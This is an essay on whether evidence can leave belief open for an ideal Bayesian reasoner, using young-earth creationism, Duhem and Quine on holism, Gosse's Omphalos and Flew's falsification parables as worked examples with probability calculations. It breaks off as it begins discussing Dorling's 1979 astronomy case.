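# Whether evidence can underdetermine belief for an ideal reasoner

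## What does it mean for evidence to leave belief open?

Philosophers call it underdetermination when the evidence does not settle what to believe. The term comes from the philosophy of science, but the problem is wider than science. Could a reasoner who had seen every rock, fossil and star, and who made no mistakes in thinking about them, still believe that the earth is a few thousand years old?

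Many people believe the earth is young, though none of them has examined all the geological evidence. Tiscareno (2025), a research scientist at the SETI Institute, describes young-earth creationists as Christians who think the only valid reading of the Bible puts the earth's age at 10,000 years or less, and who also claim scientific evidence for that age. Many others accept an age of about 4.6 billion years, and many of those affirm that God was closely involved in the earth's creation. The young-earth doctrine therefore concerns only the planet's age, and someone can reject it without rejecting religion.

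The standard illustration of underdetermination, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, is a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. Anyone who knows this can rule out six oranges, which would cost $12. But one orange and eight apples would cost $10, as would two oranges and six apples. If the shopper bought at least one of each fruit, four combinations are possible, and the prices and total give no reason to favor any one of them.

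Looking in the bag would settle the matter, so this is a transient case, in which the evidence at hand leaves the choice open but more is available. Much ordinary science is like this. Children who play violent video games may also be more aggressive in the playground, and that correlation fits three explanations: the games cause the aggression, aggressive children seek out the games, or something else, such as bullying, causes both. In a permanent case, all possible evidence would leave the choice open. We can test for permanence by considering the reasoner who has seen every rock, fossil and star, because that reasoner has no more evidence to gather.

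Some writers hold that no body of evidence, however extensive, can determine the content of a scientific theory, as Norton (2003) puts their thesis. Norton treats it as the first step of a "gap argument", in which something other than evidence has to fill the gap, and regards the argument as too easy. One difficulty is that "underdetermination" covers two problems. The holist problem is about which assumption to give up when a prediction fails, and the contrastive problem is about rival theories that the same evidence supports. Another difficulty is that whether evidence determines what a reasoner should believe depends on how well that reasoner thinks.

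### The ideal reasoner

People keep beliefs for many reasons unrelated to the limits of evidence. They forget things, make arithmetic mistakes, or fail to look things up. An ideal reasoner has none of these failings. Its degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, it sees every logical consequence, and it updates on all its evidence.

A degree of belief, or credence, is a number between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains what the laws of probability require of credences in a set of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities. The credences must never be negative and must sum to 1, and the credence in any claim must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. The traditional argument for obeying these laws uses bets. Suppose someone has credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, and so pays $75 for a ticket worth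 $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they will get back only $100 of the $105 they spent, whether or not the claim is true.

An ideal reasoner must also see every logical consequence, since a logical truth holds in every possibility and so must get credence 1. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entailed an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years, and he became more confident in the theory without making any new observation. An ideal reasoner could not gain confidence this way, because it would have seen the entailment as soon as it considered the theory. So nobody can argue an ideal reasoner out of a doctrine by pointing out what the doctrine implies, because only a new observation can change what it believes.

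When the ideal reasoner observes something, it conditionalises. It sets the probability of every possibility the evidence excludes to zero, and scales up the rest by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. This preserves the ratios between the remaining possibilities, so a reasoner who thought eight apples twice as likely as six before seeing the bill still thinks so afterwards. It must conditionalise on everything it has just learned, not only the convenient part.

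No human being meets this standard, and critics of Bayesian epistemology have often objected that a standard nobody can meet cannot be a norm. But the idealisation helps with the question about the earth, because if an ideal reasoner could keep the doctrine, then keeping it need not involve an error of logic or a refusal to look at the evidence.

The definition of an ideal reasoner does not specify a prior, meaning the credences the reasoner has before the evidence comes in. Suppose two ideal reasoners each observe a hundred ravens, all black. Depending on their priors, one may become more confident that the next raven will be black while the other becomes less confident. The laws of probability permit both responses, and Bayesians disagree about whether anything further, perhaps a preference for simplicity, should narrow the choice of priors.

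### How evidence moves a credence

Bayes' theorem connects the prior to the posterior, the credence after the evidence. It is easiest to use in the form of odds, where the odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the rule, which in words is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

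and in symbols, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. By Bayes' theorem, P(H | E) equals P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E), and the same formula holds with not-H in place of H. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E) and shows that the odds of H given the evidence equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

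Suppose a reasoner starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the earth is old rather than young. It then makes ten independent observations, each twice as probable if the earth is old as if it is young. Each observation doubles the odds, so ten multiply them by 1,024 and bring them to 1,024 to 1,000, or about even. Ten more observations of the same modest strength would take the odds past 1,000 to 1 in favour of an old earth.

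That example depends on the results being independent, meaning that, given the age of the earth, one result does not make another any more or less probable. Ten readings from a single badly calibrated instrument would not count as ten doublings, or anything close.

The rule also makes underdetermination precise. If two hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and multiplying by 1 leaves their relative odds unchanged. Each of the four baskets of fruit guarantees a bill of $10, so seeing the bill doesn't change the reasoner's relative odds among the four. More evidence doesn't change them either if every item has a ratio of 1. Similarly, the rocks favor an old earth only to the extent that an old earth predicts them better than a young earth does, which depends on what else the believer in a young earth assumes.

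### Certainty and near-certainty

A reasoner who begins with a credence of exactly 1 is in a peculiar position. Let H be the doctrine, and let E be any evidence that had positive probability:

If P(H) = 1, then P(not-H and E) = 0, so P(H and E) = P(E). Therefore P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(E) / P(E) = 1.

So the credence stays at 1 through any amount of such evidence. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised a version of conditionalising for uncertain evidence, where a glimpse or a rumour raises the credence in E without making E certain. A doctrine with credence 1 keeps that credence under his rule too, because its credence is 1 given E and 1 given not-E.

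Unlike a reasoner that starts with a credence of 1, one that starts at 0.999999 can change its mind. Its odds of an old earth are 1 to 999,999, and twenty of the observations described above bring them to slightly better than even. Thirty bring them to more than 1,000 to 1. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* uses log odds to explain why a difference of one part in a million matters so much. Each piece of evidence adds or subtracts a finite amount on that scale, and certainty lies infinitely far away.

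The proviso about positive probability matters because the formula otherwise divides by zero. Suppose the doctrine rules out some observation, so a reasoner certain of the doctrine gives that observation probability 0. If the observation is made anyway, standard conditionalising does not specify what the reasoner should then believe. Some theorists prefer to treat conditional credences as basic so that the new credences can be defined in such cases. On their approach, a reasoner can stop being certain of something if they observe what they had given probability 0.

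The usual advice is to avoid this position. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, a page from a Cambridge programme on the public understanding of risk, advises reserving probability 1 for what logic can show to be true and probability 0 for what logic can show to be false. The statistician Dennis Lindley named this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's appeal to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley suggested giving even the hypothesis that the moon is made of green cheese a probability of about one in a million, because if you gave it 0, even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change your mind.

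This may be only advice, or it may be a law that an ideal reasoner must obey. Philosophers discuss a closely related principle called Regularity, which Easwaran states as the principle that a rational agent has credence 0 only in what is impossible from its own point of view. One argument for Regularity is that someone certain the earth is young should be willing to pay $100 for a ticket that returns $100 if the earth is young, a purchase that can lose money but can never make any. However, accepting a bet that might lose money is a less serious fault than accepting one that is guaranteed to. There is also a counterexample that is hard to dismiss, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology. A reasoner who spreads its credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin, from 0 to 1, gives each interval a credence equal to its length. The claim that the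 bias is exactly 0.5 corresponds to an interval of length zero, so it gets credence 0, even though it might well be true and nothing seems wrong with the reasoner. Some defenders of Regularity respond by using infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Other philosophers give up the principle.

The definition of the ideal reasoner therefore doesn't include Cromwell's rule. A reasoner could start out certain that the earth is young and, without breaking any law of probability, remain certain after every observation to which it had assigned a nonzero probability. This is an easy way for a doctrine to survive, because the prior alone protects it and the geological evidence has no effect. The harder case is a doctrine that starts with a probability below 1 and that evidence could in principle overturn.

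### Four meanings of "the doctrine fits the evidence"

People who say that a young earth fits the evidence could be making any of these claims:

1. The doctrine is logically consistent with the evidence.
2. Someone could, psychologically, go on believing it.
3. A coherent reasoner could give it high credence.
4. Believing it is rational.

Consistency is the easiest relation between a theory and the evidence to establish. The doctrine of a young earth is consistent with the price of oranges, but the price of oranges doesn't support it. As Laudan points out in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, a theory can be compatible with the evidence without entailing it, explaining it or drawing any support from it. A believer can even restore consistency after a failed prediction by deleting whichever background assumption led from the doctrine to the prediction, but then has no explanation for what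 was observed.

The psychological claim, that people can keep a belief whatever the evidence, is plainly true. Kurt Wise, a creationist with scientific training, has written that if all the evidence in the universe turned against creationism, he would admit it and remain a creationist because of what scripture seems to say. Laudan finds two readings of the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's remark that one may hold on to any theory "come what may". If "may" means that people are able to do this, Laudan calls the remark a truism. If it means that doing so is always rational, it is a remarkable thesis that Laudan thinks Quine never argued for.

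The claim about coherence adds very little by itself to the claim about consistency, although it looks much stronger. Imagine a prior that puts 0.99 of its weight on worlds in which the earth is young and the rocks look exactly as they actually do. A reasoner with that prior examines the rocks, conditionalises correctly, and ends with a credence of at least 0.99 in a young earth. A similar prior can be constructed for any doctrine that is consistent with the evidence. Such a prior is bizarre, because it gives nearly all its weight to one exact arrangement of isotopes and fossils before anyone has examined the rocks, but the laws of probability don't rule it out.

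The main disagreement is over whether rationality has such a clause. Subjective Bayesians hold that every coherent prior is permissible, so they count the reasoner with the bizarre prior as being as rational as any other. Objective Bayesians want a further requirement, such as freedom from bias. Laudan, who is not a Bayesian, holds that a person can rationally retain a theory only if they have reasons for it at least as strong as the reasons for any known rival. By that standard, the flat-earth theory is not on a par with the round-earth theory, no matter how many ways there are to make it consistent with the photographs.

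Laudan complains that writers in this literature show that a belief is consistent with the evidence and then assume that it is rational. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake of showing that a belief is unreasonable and then assuming that it is inconsistent with the evidence. Even if a geologist has shown that it is unreasonable to believe in a young earth, a creationist can correctly reply that the rocks don't logically rule one out.

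## Can any doctrine be made to fit whatever is observed?

To date a rock, a geologist measures the isotopes in it and works out how long they have been decaying. The geologist assumes that the isotopes have always decayed at today's rate and that none have leaked in or out. Someone who believes in a young earth can accept every measurement and keep that belief by rejecting one of those assumptions. Physicists have the same freedom when one of their predictions fails, and philosophical discussion of holist underdetermination began with physics.

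### Which assumption failed?

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* (1906) that no experiment in physics can refute an isolated hypothesis. A physicist needs theory even to read an instrument, since a thermometer reading means nothing to someone who has no idea why the mercury rises. So every test relies on a group of theories, most of which the physicist isn't trying to test.

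Duhem's main example is an experiment on whether light consists of particles or waves. Newton thought that the sun and other bright bodies emit tiny projectiles, which the matter in their path attracts or repels. With some further assumptions about those forces, this "emission" theory implies that the refractive index of water, which measures how sharply light bends on entering it from air, equals the speed of light in water divided by its speed in air. The index is about 1.33, so light should travel a third faster in water than in air. If light is a wave, it should travel more slowly in water.

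François Arago proposed a way to compare the speeds of light in air and in water, and Léon Foucault built a working apparatus to do it. An observer looking at light from a turning mirror sees a colourless spot and a greenish one, which comes from light that has passed through water. If the greenish spot is on the left, light travels faster in water, and if it is on the right, light travels faster in air. Foucault found the greenish spot on the right.

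Arago seems to have thought that this result would finish off the particles for good. Duhem disagreed, for reasons that go step by step:

1. The hypothesis that light consists of projectiles (H) implies nothing about speed in water by itself. The prediction follows only from H together with auxiliary hypotheses (A₁, A₂ and so on) about the forces on the projectiles and the workings of the apparatus.
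2. The prediction turned out to be false.
3. Therefore H and the auxiliary hypotheses are not all true.
4. Logic does not reveal which of them is false.

A physicist could therefore keep the hypothesis that light consists of projectiles and change the account of the forces. Duhem was confident that physicists would have built a working optics on that basis if they had cared to. Even the conclusion that light travels faster in air needs auxiliary hypotheses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, observers saw only a greenish spot to the right of a whitish one.

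Duhem also described a case in which someone had worked out how to rescue a hypothesis from contrary evidence. F. E. Neumann held that the vibrations in polarised light are parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener deduced that, if Neumann was right, a certain arrangement of light beams would produce alternating dark and light bands. No such bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light measures the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that if brightness measures potential energy instead, Neumann's hypothesis fits the experiment. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose the patient as a whole, unlike a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and inspect each wheel.

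Sometimes it is right to blame an auxiliary hypothesis. When Newton's mechanics gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, astronomers gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, and their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Newton's mechanics also gave a slightly wrong orbit for Mercury, and astronomers tried the same approach, proposing a planet called Vulcan between Mercury and the sun. But Vulcan did not exist, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the anomaly went unexplained until general relativity replaced Newton's theory.

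Before anyone looked for the planets, the two proposals had much the same merits, and the success of the first gave astronomers good reason to try the second. Astronomers distinguished them by observation rather than logic, because each proposal put a planet where they could look for it with a telescope. An astronomer could still have defended Vulcan by adding that it was invisible. Duhem's argument neither rules out nor supports that defense. It establishes that logic alone never identifies which assumption is at fault when a prediction fails, which is compatible with some assumptions being far more likely to be at fault than others.

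### "Come what may"

Duhem wrote about physics, and Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, extended his point to all knowledge, including mathematics and logic. Quine pictured a person's beliefs as a single fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When an experience conflicts with the fabric, the person has to change something but has a lot of choice about what. Quine concluded that "any statement can be held true come what may" if its holder makes drastic enough adjustments elsewhere. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, but sees none when walking down it, can keep the belief by pleading hallucination or by amending the laws of logic. By the same reasoning, no belief is safe from revision, and Quine noted that people had proposed giving up the law of the excluded middle (that every statement is either true or false) to simplify quantum mechanics.

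Quine didn't think all of these adjustments were sensible. People prefer to disturb their existing beliefs as little as possible and to keep the whole system simple, and Quine regarded those preferences as rational. He claimed only that experience does not determine which adjustment to make.

Laudan considers the possible ways to rescue a belief from contrary evidence. A believer who decides that "Elm Street" now means Oak Street, which does have brick houses, has kept only the wording of the original belief. People can plead hallucination or abandon a rule of logic, but Quine gives no reason to think this would be reasonable. The remaining option is to change the auxiliary hypotheses. Deleting one always restores consistency, but it can also remove explanations that were part of the reason for accepting the theory. It is much harder to find a replacement from which the awkward observation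 follows, as Poincaré did for Neumann. Laudan says nobody has proved that a nontrivial replacement always exists.

Laudan also points out that the number of equally supported rivals matters. Every theory may have at least one rival that the evidence supports equally well, which would be interesting. But the conclusion that anyone may believe anything requires every rival to be equally well supported. Laudan reads Quine's later book *Word and Object* as arguing only for the weaker claim, that there is at least one.

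Kyle Stanford, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, thinks Laudan's reply is too quick. Laudan relies on principles of good reasoning that go beyond deductive logic, such as a preference for theories that explain more. In Quine's picture, those principles are themselves among the beliefs a person can revise, and the resulting system will probably look rational by its own standards. Criticising it by the old standards assumes what is in dispute.

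Laudan shows that Quine's argument doesn't support the idea that all doctrines are equally reasonable, and Kyle Stanford shows that Laudan has no neutral way to refute a person who rejects the standards as well as the conclusion. But an ideal reasoner has much less room than Quine's believer does. By definition it follows logic and the laws of probability, so it can't give up the law of excluded middle to save the belief that the earth is young. It also can't dismiss an observation as a hallucination whenever that would be convenient, because its existing credences determine how probable a hallucination is, given what it seemed to see. The same goes for a change in the rate of radioactive decay. An ideal reasoner can blame an auxiliary hypothesis only to the extent that its prior allows, and doing so generally lowers the doctrine's probability. Quine's argument leaves open only the prior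 itself for such a reasoner.

### Rivals that fit equally well

Duhem's second point was that even if Foucault's experiment had refuted the particle theory of light outright, it would not have proved that light is a wave in a mechanical medium, because there might be a third possibility. Maxwell provided one when he showed that light could equally well be a periodic electrical disturbance. Eliminating rivals proves a theory true only if the list of rivals is complete, and a physicist never knows that it is.

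This is the contrastive problem, which curve-fitting illustrates. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. A new point rules out infinitely many of them and leaves infinitely many others. But any two of those curves differ somewhere, so a further point could always rule out at least one of them. The worrying case for a reasoner with all the evidence is a pair of theories whose predictions never differ.

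Bas van Fraassen gives an example from Newton's physics, in which no experiment can detect whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant speed in a straight line. So the theory "Newton's laws hold and the universe is at rest" has a rival for every speed and direction. All of these theories are empirically equivalent, meaning that they make the same predictions, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1 for every possible observation.

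Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied in 1991 that evidence may later distinguish between two theories that are empirically equivalent today, because new instruments change what people can observe and the auxiliary hypotheses that connect a theory to observation change as well. The astronomies of Ptolemy and Copernicus once seemed to account equally well for the positions of the planets. Then Galileo's telescope showed Venus going through a full set of phases, which Ptolemy's arrangement does not allow.

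Laudan and Leplin's argument gives working scientists a good reason not to despair. It helps less with the present question, because a reasoner who has all the evidence can't expect better instruments to supply more. The usual reply is to compare whole systems of the world, with every auxiliary hypothesis included, and an ideal reasoner assigns credences to those anyway.

Their second argument holds up better. Two theories can have the same observable consequences and still differ in support, for instance because one follows from a more general theory that has had other successes. In Bayesian terms, evidence that neither theory entails may still be more probable on one than on the other. So the likelihood ratio is guaranteed to be 1 only if the theories share all their strict predictions and also give the same probability to everything they leave uncertain.

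Critics also object that nobody needs to choose between the Newtonian universes. A Newtonian can sensibly drop the claim about absolute speed and keep the rest of the theory. Even someone who picked the wrong speed would be right about nearly everything else. The same advice wouldn't help a believer in a young earth, who would have to drop the doctrine itself.

A few examples are less artificial. John Earman pointed out that general relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that an observer could not tell apart even by living forever. If so, some underdetermination is permanent, and perfect reasoning doesn't remove it. Earman conceded that his examples don't settle how widespread it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of science think that the convincing cases all come from one highly mathematical part of physics and that we can learn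 little from them about the rest. They disagree about whether historical sciences such as geology face more or less underdetermination than particle physics.

Kyle Stanford thinks that the search for perfectly equivalent theories is a distraction. The history of science suggests a more ordinary worry, that people keep failing to think of good theories. The evidence that supported Aristotle's mechanics also supported Descartes's, which nobody had yet conceived. The same thing happened with Newton's mechanics and again with the mechanics of the twentieth century. Stanford infers that there are probably unconceived alternatives to today's theories that today's evidence supports just as well. *Underdetermination in Science* questions this inference because later evidence has already settled many of the best-known cases, and it is unclear why new ones should keep appearing.

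If an ideal reasoner's credences cover only some of the possible hypotheses, it can conditionalise flawlessly and still become very confident in the best of those, even if all of them are false. This does not favour a young earth in particular. Some future theory may well replace parts of present-day geology, but the historical record gives no reason to expect that it will make the planet a million times younger.

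### A world created with a past

In 1857 the English naturalist Philip Henry Gosse published a book about the age of the earth that parallels van Fraassen's example about the speed of the universe. Gosse was a leading member of the Brethren, an evangelical Christian movement, and a popular science writer who knew the geological evidence well. He dismissed attempts to fit the formation of the rocks into the centuries before Noah's flood, or into the flood itself. He admitted that the evidence for a long past was a "mighty array".

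The book was called *Omphalos*, the Greek for navel. Its argument starts from two assumptions, that God created matter out of nothing and that species never change. Gosse observed that living things go through a cycle with no natural starting point. A cow was once a calf, before that an embryo, and before that an egg inside an earlier cow. If God created the first cow, God had to start the cycle at some stage, and at any stage the new animal would carry the marks of earlier stages that had never happened. Starting with a seed instead of a plant wouldn't help, because a bean has a scar where it was attached to the pod.

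Much of the book consists of examples. In one, Gosse imagines showing a botanist a tree-fern the moment after its creation. The botanist counts about a dozen living fronds, as many withered ones and some 150 scars where old fronds have dropped off, assumes that six fronds grow each year, and concludes that the plant is at least thirty years old. The botanist has reasoned correctly, but the fern is less than five minutes old. Similarly, Adam would have had a navel although he was never born. Gosse called such marks "prochronic", meaning that they point to a time before the thing's real history began.

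Gosse then proposed that the same might be true of the planet. God might have conceived a complete history of the earth, with all its geological ages, and made it real from some point partway through. The earth would then have looked exactly as if the earlier ages had happened, fossils included. Gosse even imagined 1857 as the chosen year, with half-built houses, half-worn clothes in the wardrobes, ships already at sea and bodies decaying in the burial grounds. Light from distant stars was no difficulty, since God could have created the waves already arriving at the observer's eye.

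It is hard to think of an observation that would count against this theory, as Gosse himself acknowledged. He said geologists could work exactly as before and keep every conclusion except the actual dates. They could even keep talking about vast ages, so long as they understood that those ages had passed only in the mind of God.

Gosse's book was poorly received. The Spectator's anonymous review, *Gosse's Omphalos* (January 1858), praised the summary of geology but called the argument one of the most fallacious the magazine had come across. The reviewer objected that a single fossil might be a created relic, but that thousands of specimens of one species prove that generations succeeded one another. This doesn't refute the argument, since a creator who can make one fossil can make thousands. The reviewer raised a stronger objection by asking why God would create half-finished human paintings.

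The objection people remember came from Charles Kingsley, the clergyman and novelist, who couldn't believe that God had written on the rocks "one enormous and superfluous lie" (quoted in The New York Review of Books). In a longer extract in the encyclopedia article *Omphalos (book)*, Kingsley adds that his conscience, not his reason, revolted. He thought that an honest God would not have made the rocks that way, not that the rocks contradict Gosse's theory. His objection is a religious reason for giving the theory a low prior.

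Accounts of how badly the book did are not wholly reliable. Catalyst's short profile *Philip Henry Gosse* (2016) reports that scientists and theologians both rejected it and that the unsold copies were pulped. The Church Times says that reviewers who raved about Gosse's other books ignored this one. The best-known description, in which atheists and Christians alike laughed and threw the book away, comes from a memoir that Gosse's son Edmund published fifty years later, and the encyclopedia article *Philip Henry Gosse* accuses Edmund of mythologising the affair. Edmund also had to correct a story going round in 1890 that his father believed Satan had arranged the strata to deceive people. His letter in *The Late Mr. P. H. Gosse and Geology* calls the idea irreligious and ridiculous. John Burgeson's *Omphalos*, a review of a reprint, quotes what is perhaps the fairest verdict, the science writer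 Martin Gardner's view that the book won no converts and that its theory was logically perfect.

Bertrand Russell later removed the theology and shortened the timescale. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), he remarked that it is logically possible that the world began five minutes ago, exactly as it then was, with people who "remembered" a past that never happened. Nothing that happens now or later can disprove this. Russell did not take the hypothesis seriously and thought it tenable but uninteresting, like other sceptical hypotheses.

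Bayes' theorem shows exactly what Gosse's theory achieves. Let O be the hypothesis that the earth is old, and let G be the hypothesis that God created it about 6,000 years ago just as O would have left it at that date. For any evidence E that people have since collected or ever will:

P(E | G) = P(E | O), so the likelihood ratio is 1.

The odds between G and O therefore never change. A reasoner who begins by thinking O ten times as probable as G will still think so after examining every fossil on earth. G fits the fossils as well as O does because its predictions are copies of O's. G provides no independent way to predict which fossils lie in which layer, so anyone who wants to know what G predicts has to work out what O predicts.

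The situation is different if we also consider a plainer young-earth hypothesis, Y, on which God created the earth recently and without traces of an earlier past. Suppose a reasoner strongly favours Y at first, then makes two observations, each a thousand times as probable on O, and so also on G, as on Y.

| | Y: young, no false past | O: old | G: young, false past |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
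| After one observation | 8.3% | 83.3% | 8.3% |
| After two | 0.01% | 90.9% | 9.1% |

The evidence reduces the reasoner's credence in Y to almost zero. But the total credence in a young earth stops falling at about 9%, because O is always ten times as probable as G. If the starting credences in O and G were swapped, the same two observations would leave the reasoner about 91% confident that the earth is young. In either case, more evidence would not change the relative probability of O and G.

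An ideal reasoner can therefore keep the doctrine without a bizarre prior that gives high probability to one exact arrangement of fossils. It only needs a prior that favours G over O. The geological evidence did not produce that preference and can't remove it. The evidence also doesn't favour 6,000 years over any other figure, since the same reasoning would work for a world created in 1857 or five minutes ago. Gosse took the date from scripture. In his closing pages he dismisses geology as evidence and relies only on the biblical statement that God made heaven and earth in six days.

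Philosophers have since found ways to construct a rival of this kind for any theory. One of André Kukla's methods takes a theory T and constructs a rival on which T holds whenever somebody is observing and a quite different theory holds the rest of the time. Laudan and Leplin dismissed this as trickery and named two faults, which *Underdetermination in Science* explains. Such a rival is parasitic, because it depends entirely on the original theory for its predictions, and superfluous, because whatever it adds has no observable consequences. Gosse's theory has both faults. These faults are reasons to give a theory a low prior, but they are not evidence against it, and respectable theories sometimes contain parts that nobody can test.

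Most young-earth creationists have not adopted Gosse's defense. Those who claim scientific evidence for a recent creation expect the rocks to look different from those of an old earth, so their doctrine is closer to Y, and the rocks can count against it.

### The invisible gardener

A doctrine that no observation could ever count against may seem to make no claim. Antony Flew made that charge against religious belief in 1950, in a paper for an Oxford undergraduate journal. Fifty years later, in *Theology & Falsification*, Flew recalled that debates about God at Oxford had been growing sterile. The logical positivists held that statements about God had no literal meaning, which their opponents found intolerable. Flew wanted to ask a more specific question.

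Flew, Hare and Mitchell (1971) debate this question through three parables in *Theology & Falsification*. In Flew's, two explorers find a clearing in the jungle where flowers grow among the weeds. One says a gardener must tend it, and the other says there is no gardener. They keep watch and see nobody. In case the gardener is invisible, they put up an electrified fence and patrol it with bloodhounds. They hear no cries, and the dogs never bark. The believer still insists there is a gardener, but one who can't be touched, has no scent, makes no sound and doesn't feel electric shocks. The sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener at all.

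Flew argued that to assert something is to deny its opposite. Whatever would count against an assertion is part of what it denies, so if nothing would count against it, it denies nothing and therefore asserts nothing. He thought that religious claims often lose their content this way, through "a thousand qualifications". For example, a believer says that God loves us as a father loves his children. When a child is dying of throat cancer and God does nothing visible to help, the believer explains that God's love is not merely human love. Flew asked his fellow contributors what would have to happen for them to admit that God does not love us, or does not exist.

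*Omphalos* raises a problem for this argument. Gosse's theory is compatible with everything that anyone will ever observe, yet it asserts something, since it denies that animals lived on earth a million years ago. To conclude that a claim asserts nothing because no observation would count against it, Flew must also assume that the claim's meaning lies wholly in the observations that would count for or against it. Laudan and Leplin criticize this habit of turning questions about evidence into questions about meaning. Quine's view makes the assumption look even worse, because if statements can be tested against experience only in groups, many good statements of physics also have no observations of their own that would count for or against them.

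What Flew does get right has to do with support. The laws of probability require that

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E).

A reasoner's present credence is an average of the credences it would have after each possible result, so if no result could lower it, none could raise it. Believers who protect a doctrine from all contrary evidence therefore can't legitimately cite any evidence in its favour. The explorer first cited the flowers as evidence of a gardener, but by the end can no longer do so.

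R. M. Hare conceded that Flew had won the argument on Flew's own terms, and tried to change those terms. In his parable, a lunatic is convinced that all the Oxford dons want to murder him. Friends introduce him to the mildest dons they can find, but he replies that their friendliness only shows how cunning they are. By Flew's test the lunatic asserts nothing, yet he clearly differs from everyone else in an important way, which Hare called a difference of "blik". Sane people also have a blik about dons, but a better one. Hare's trust in the steering of his car was another blik, since no finite number of safe journeys could establish that the steel would hold next time. A person who believed that everything happens by pure chance would not contradict any observation, but could not explain, predict or plan anything.

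A blik is like a prior in that it governs how someone interprets evidence, and observation alone doesn't supply it. Hare's account works badly for religion because, as Flew points out in *Flew's Response to Hare*, most believers intend to say something about how the universe is. If "you ought to, because it is God's will" means no more than "you ought to", then the mention of God gives no reason, and Flew compares it to a dud cheque. Hare's account fits belief in a young earth even less well, because "about 6,000 years" is a claim about a date.

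Basil Mitchell thought that Flew had misdescribed believers. Theologians don't deny that suffering counts against the love of God, which is why they struggle with the problem of evil. In Mitchell's parable, a member of the resistance in an occupied country meets a Stranger, who claims to command the resistance and asks to be trusted whatever happens. After a night of conversation the partisan is completely convinced. Later the Stranger is sometimes seen helping the resistance and sometimes, in police uniform, handing patriots over to the enemy. The partisan still says that the Stranger is on their side. But he feels the force of the contrary evidence, and he had a reason for his initial trust, which Hare's lunatic did not. Many things count against his belief, but none decisively. Mitchell says it is impossible to state in advance how long the partisan can go on before his position becomes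 silly, and that this depends partly on the impression the Stranger first made.

An ideal reasoner could behave like this for a while. If the first meeting left it with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the Stranger was loyal, and each betrayal halved them, it would take ten betrayals to bring the odds to about even, and every act of help in between would raise them again. But the partisan also promised to trust the Stranger no matter what, and a reasoner who conditionalises cannot guarantee that. If the betrayals continued without enough help to offset them, its credence in the Stranger's loyalty would eventually collapse. A partisan who still said "he is on our side" at that point would be keeping his promise and no longer reporting what the evidence supported.

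## What does it cost to explain away contrary evidence?

Suppose a geologist finds that a rock contains far more decay products than 6,000 years could produce at today's rates, and a believer in a young earth replies that isotopes used to decay faster. An ideal reasoner can attribute the result to faster decay only as far as its prior allows, and Bayes' theorem determines how much the finding lowers the probability of a young earth.

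Let D be the doctrine that the earth is young and R its only rival, that the earth is old. Let A be the auxiliary hypothesis that decay rates have never changed. The reasoner starts with a credence of 0.9 in D and 0.8 in A, and thinks A equally probable whichever of D and R is true. D and A together rule out the measurement. If D is true and A is false, the measurement has a probability of 0.5. If R is true, it has a probability of 0.5 whatever the decay rates did. (These are invented numbers, and generous to the doctrine.)

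| | Credence before | Probability of the measurement | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and A | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D without A | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| R and A | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| R without A | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.14, gives the last column. Credence in the doctrine falls from 0.9 to 0.64, and credence in the auxiliary falls from 0.8 to 0.29. Credence in the auxiliary falls further because the auxiliary can now be true only if the earth is old, which the reasoner initially thought improbable.

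The odds on D fall from 9 to 1.8, a fifth of what they were, because the reasoner's prior credence in the excuse, "not A", was 0.2. Whenever the excuse makes an observation exactly as probable as the rival does, the odds on the doctrine are multiplied by the prior probability of the excuse. A believer who had already thought there was a 50% chance that decay rates had changed would lose only half the odds, and one who had thought the chance was one in a thousand would lose nearly all of them.

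### A failure that cost almost nothing

When evidence contradicts their theory, scientists sometimes blame an auxiliary hypothesis and go on trusting the theory almost as much as before. In 1979, the philosopher Jon Dorling used a case from astronomy to show that this can be the right response. He re-examined the numbers in 1982, in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*.

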